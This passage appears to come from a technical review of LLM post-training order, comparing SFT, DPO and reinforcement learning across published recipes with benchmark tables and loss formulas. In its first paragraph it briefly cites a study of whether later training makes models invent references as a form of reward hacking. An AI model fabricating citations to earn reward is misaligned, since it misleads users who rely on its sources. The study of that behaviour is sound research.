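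The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 (2024) adds reinforcement learning after SFT and DPO. The institute released a checkpoint from each stage, and did the same for its OLMo 2 models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses these checkpoints to test whether later training makes models invent more references. Outsiders can use the checkpoints to measure what each stage adds to the previous one, but none comes from a model that went straight from pretraining to DPO.

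The developers of SmolLM3, a small open model, also released their SFT checkpoint. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO with the same settings on this checkpoint and seven other SFT models. DPO on Tülu 3's preference data raised every model's average score across 14 benchmarks, by between 1.3 and 4.3 points. The models ranked the same after DPO as before it, except that the bottom two swapped places.

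Models that scored higher after SFT therefore usually still scored higher after preference optimisation, though these models also differ in size and pretraining. The choice of preference data also affected scores. SmolLM3 scored 46.6 after SFT and between 45.7 and 52.0 after DPO on different datasets.

Three reports depart further from the standard order. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a family of open models, *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a model with about a billion parameters, and in *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) adapt existing models to professional work. RL in the table stands for reinforcement learning.

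| Model | Year | Main stages, in order | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | SFT, DPO (several rounds) | DPO was cheaper than PPO and performed better |
| Apertus 1.5 | 2026 | SFT, RL, DPO, further alignment | DPO lengthens the chat answers that RL had shortened |
| Limite 1B | 2026 | Distillation, DPO, RL, short SFT stages | SFT introduces specific abilities and RL sharpens them |
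| Thomson | 2026 | Realignment of a chat model, more pretraining, DPO, RL | A separate SFT stage damaged general abilities |

In Apertus 1.5, reinforcement learning raised scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, by 5.6 points for the 8B model and 7.3 for the 70B model. DPO then raised their AlpacaEval scores by 12.1 and 33.5 points, respectively. It also increased the 70B model's average chat answer from 253 to 495 tokens, so part of that model's AlpacaEval gain may come from longer answers if the score isn't corrected for length.

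*Apertus 1.5* treats the change after each stage as that stage's contribution. This is reasonable as long as readers understand that the contribution depends on the earlier stages. The gain from DPO after SFT and reinforcement learning doesn't show what DPO would have done without them.

Limite 1B goes from a base model to DPO without a stage called SFT, but a comparatively long distillation stage comes first. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a stronger one, so it can teach much of what SFT normally would. The SFT stages come after DPO and are short, with longer worked examples than the model has seen before. The recipe therefore doesn't show that DPO can start without imitation training.

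### What happens when developers change a stage

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a study of chemistry models, tests the removal of an SFT stage. The full pipeline has an initial training stage, then SFT on selected answers, then DPO. The ablation goes directly from the initial stage to DPO.

| Model | After initial stage | DPO without the second stage | Full pipeline |
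|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B | 31.0% | 37.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen 27B | 79.0% | 78.8% | 79.6% |

Skipping SFT lowered the 8B model's score by 5.7 points, about half of the full pipeline's gain. The shorter pipeline had only 7% fewer preference pairs, so a shortage of pairs doesn't explain the loss. For the 27B model, the difference was 0.8 points, with a p-value of 0.026 before correction for multiple tests. This fits the earlier evidence that more SFT helps most while a model is still learning the task. However, both versions include the initial stage, so the experiment tests a further round of SFT, not DPO from an untouched base model.

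In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to translate problems into formal logic and check them with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true. Their main measure of reliability is the share of problems that a model solves in all four attempts. For the 4B model, this share rose from 64.1% to 89.2% after SFT and then to 91.7% after DPO, so SFT produced about nine-tenths of the gain.

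They then replaced DPO with more SFT, using the same amount of computation, and tested the results on five harder benchmarks.

| Training of the 4B model | Average accuracy | Solved in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 40.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1% | 44.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 43.9% |

DPO was slightly more accurate but no more reliable. In the Zephyr experiment, by contrast, a second round of SFT made the model worse. The quality of the examples may explain the difference. Ganguly and colleagues kept only solutions that reached the right answer and passed checks on the formal reasoning, so further SFT was less likely to teach mistakes.

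The content of those examples mattered far more than the choice between DPO and extra SFT. When SFT used only the final answers, without the reasoning and calls to Z3, the model solved 12.6% of problems in all four attempts. All of these models went through SFT, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without it.

Sometimes SFT is needed for a practical reason. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of SFT, DPO and GRPO, all starting with SFT. The later stages and the tests require the model to put an option number in a particular place, and SFT teaches it to do so. The paper varies the order of the later stages because a single sequence can't separate the effect of the current stage from the effects of earlier training.

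### Thomson drops the separate SFT stage

Thomson Reuters is the clearest recent example of a developer deliberately leaving out SFT. It built its Thomson model for legal, tax and news work, with Imperial College London among its partners. Chen, Parker and colleagues report that ordinary SFT could quickly damage general abilities, even with a broad mixture that included general data. They also cite *CapTrack*'s findings on forgetting, but Thede and Winzeck worked on both *CapTrack* and Thomson, so the two reports aren't fully independent.

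But Thomson starts from models already tuned to follow instructions, Qwen3.5-397B for the larger version and Qwen3.6-35B for the smaller. Before any further training, the larger Qwen model scored 85.6% on the team's instruction-following tests. The recipe shows that a developer can improve a finished chat model without another SFT stage, but not that a base model can skip SFT.

Thomson's training also keeps much of what an SFT stage would provide. After changing the model's values, the team continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, including some instruction data and documents rewritten as tasks. This damaged skills that Qwen had learned in its earlier fine-tuning. To recover them, the team averaged the new weights with those from before this stage. Two DPO stages followed, both with an SFT term:

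$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\bar{\Delta}_w - \bar{\Delta}_l)\big) + \alpha_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}_w$ and $\bar{\Delta}_l$ are DPO's usual log-ratios, each divided by the number of tokens in its answer. The weight $\alpha_c$ multiplies the SFT loss on the chosen answer, and in the first DPO stage the team set it separately for each dataset $c$. It was large for data with strict facts or formats, and small or zero for data about style, helpfulness or refusing harmful requests, because many different answers there could be equally good.

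The SFT term can be substantial. In an earlier DPO stage, used to change the model's values, the team tried SFT weights of 0.9 and 1.0 and $\beta$ of 5 and 10. If both parts of that loss average over tokens, DPO initially pushes up the chosen answer's average log-probability with a strength of $\beta/2$, or 2.5 to 5. The SFT term adds 18% to 40% as much, versus 3% in the Hybrid-DPO comparison.

The first of the two later DPO stages improved reasoning by 5.1% and multilingual ability by 9.1% in relative terms, but coding fell by 2.9% and writing by 3.3%. After the whole pipeline, the larger model averaged 78.5, compared with 73.0 for the original Qwen model, but its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The recipe worked well overall, but these results can't show how much of the improvement came from leaving out SFT, since the final model also had new data, more pretraining and reinforcement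 learning.

### Why later reinforcement learning changes the question

If DPO is the last stage, a developer can judge it by the quality of the model's answers. If reinforcement learning follows, the model's potential to improve matters too. GRPO, for instance, scores each attempt at a problem relative to the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes an attempt with reward $r_i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose one model's four attempts earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The successful attempt has an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58, so training can make the success more common. If another model's four attempts all earn 0.4, its average reward is higher (0.4 against 0.25), but every $A_i$ is zero, so GRPO doesn't favour any attempt over the others.

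A small amount of SFT can therefore help by making success possible at all. If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, eight attempts include both a success and a failure only 0.8% of the time. At a success rate of 10%, this happens 57% of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, reports that a model produced nothing worth rewarding until it had SFT on a few hundred good examples, after which some attempts passed and others failed.

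To check that their model still had room to improve, Chen, Parker and colleagues measured the expected best reward among $k$ attempts:

$$\text{reward@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_1, \ldots, r_k)\big]$$

In the example above, picking two of the four attempts at random gives an average best reward of 0.5 for the first model and 0.4 for the second. The first model is worse with one attempt but better with two. On tasks held out from DPO training, Thomson's DPO checkpoint scored higher than the model before DPO at every $k$ tested. So DPO improved the model's usual answers without removing the better answers it could already produce. The test compared the model before and after DPO, so we can't tell from it whether SFT would have prepared the model better or worse.

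Running reinforcement learning before DPO, as Apertus does, largely avoids this concern, because reinforcement learning depends on varied answers and DPO can make them more uniform.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes begin without SFT. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, then used R1-Zero to write examples for an SFT stage in a later model. This success doesn't carry over to offline DPO. Reinforcement learning can find and repeat rare successes in the model's own answers, and it gives little or no reward for rambling. Offline DPO learns only from fixed pairs, so it can miss those rare successes and fail to discourage rambling.

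### Preparing a model with preference pairs

Chen, Shi and colleagues (*METIS-SPECS*, 2025) directly compared SFT and DPO as preparation for reinforcement learning, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about text and images. They call it a base model but label it "Instruct" in some tables, so it had probably already learned to follow instructions.

Their method has three steps:

1. Train the starting model briefly with GRPO, then have it write answers with separate sections for reasoning and the final result.
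2. Run DPO from the original starting model on about 9,000 pairs. Both answers in a pair are correct, but only the chosen one has the required format.
3. Run GRPO again, starting from the DPO model.

The idea is to teach the format first and then use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Each score below is an average across five benchmarks. The figure for GRPO alone is the average of the scores reported for the model produced by the first step.

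| Preparation | Before final GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| SFT | – | 47.7 |
| DPO, pairs also differ in correctness | 47.7 | 48.7 |
| DPO, pairs differ only in format | 47.3 | 50.0 |

DPO on format alone finished 2.4 points ahead of SFT. SFT preparation seems to have added nothing for this starting model. It did no better than going straight to GRPO, even though Chen, Shi and colleagues describe that first GRPO run as brief.

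As in the vulnerability study, the higher-scoring starting point gave the worse final result. The model that learned about correctness as well as format started slightly ahead but finished 1.3 points behind. A possible copying error weakens this result, since two of that model's five scores are identical to two decimal places before and after GRPO. On the other three benchmarks, the two models started almost level, and the one trained only on format still finished about 1.4 points ahead.

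The comparison with SFT is less decisive because the "DPO" runs also included an SFT loss on the chosen answers, with a weight of 1. In a preliminary experiment, this combination transferred better to unfamiliar formats than either DPO or SFT alone. The result therefore supports adding a preference term to the SFT loss, much as single-stage methods do, but does not support removing the SFT loss.

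The learning rate may also have put SFT at a disadvantage. Chen, Shi and colleagues used $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for both methods, which is typical for DPO but a twentieth of the rate Zephyr's developers used for SFT. The DPO route also needs an extra GRPO run to produce the chosen answers, so part of its advantage may come from more computation and better data.

Replacing those answers with ones from larger Qwen models lowered the final score from 50.0 to 49.0 with a 72B teacher and to 46.4 with a 32B teacher. With the 32B teacher, DPO left the model slightly worse than it started. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the teacher's answers and the model's own. If so, the choice of preference pairs matters as much here as the choice between SFT and DPO.
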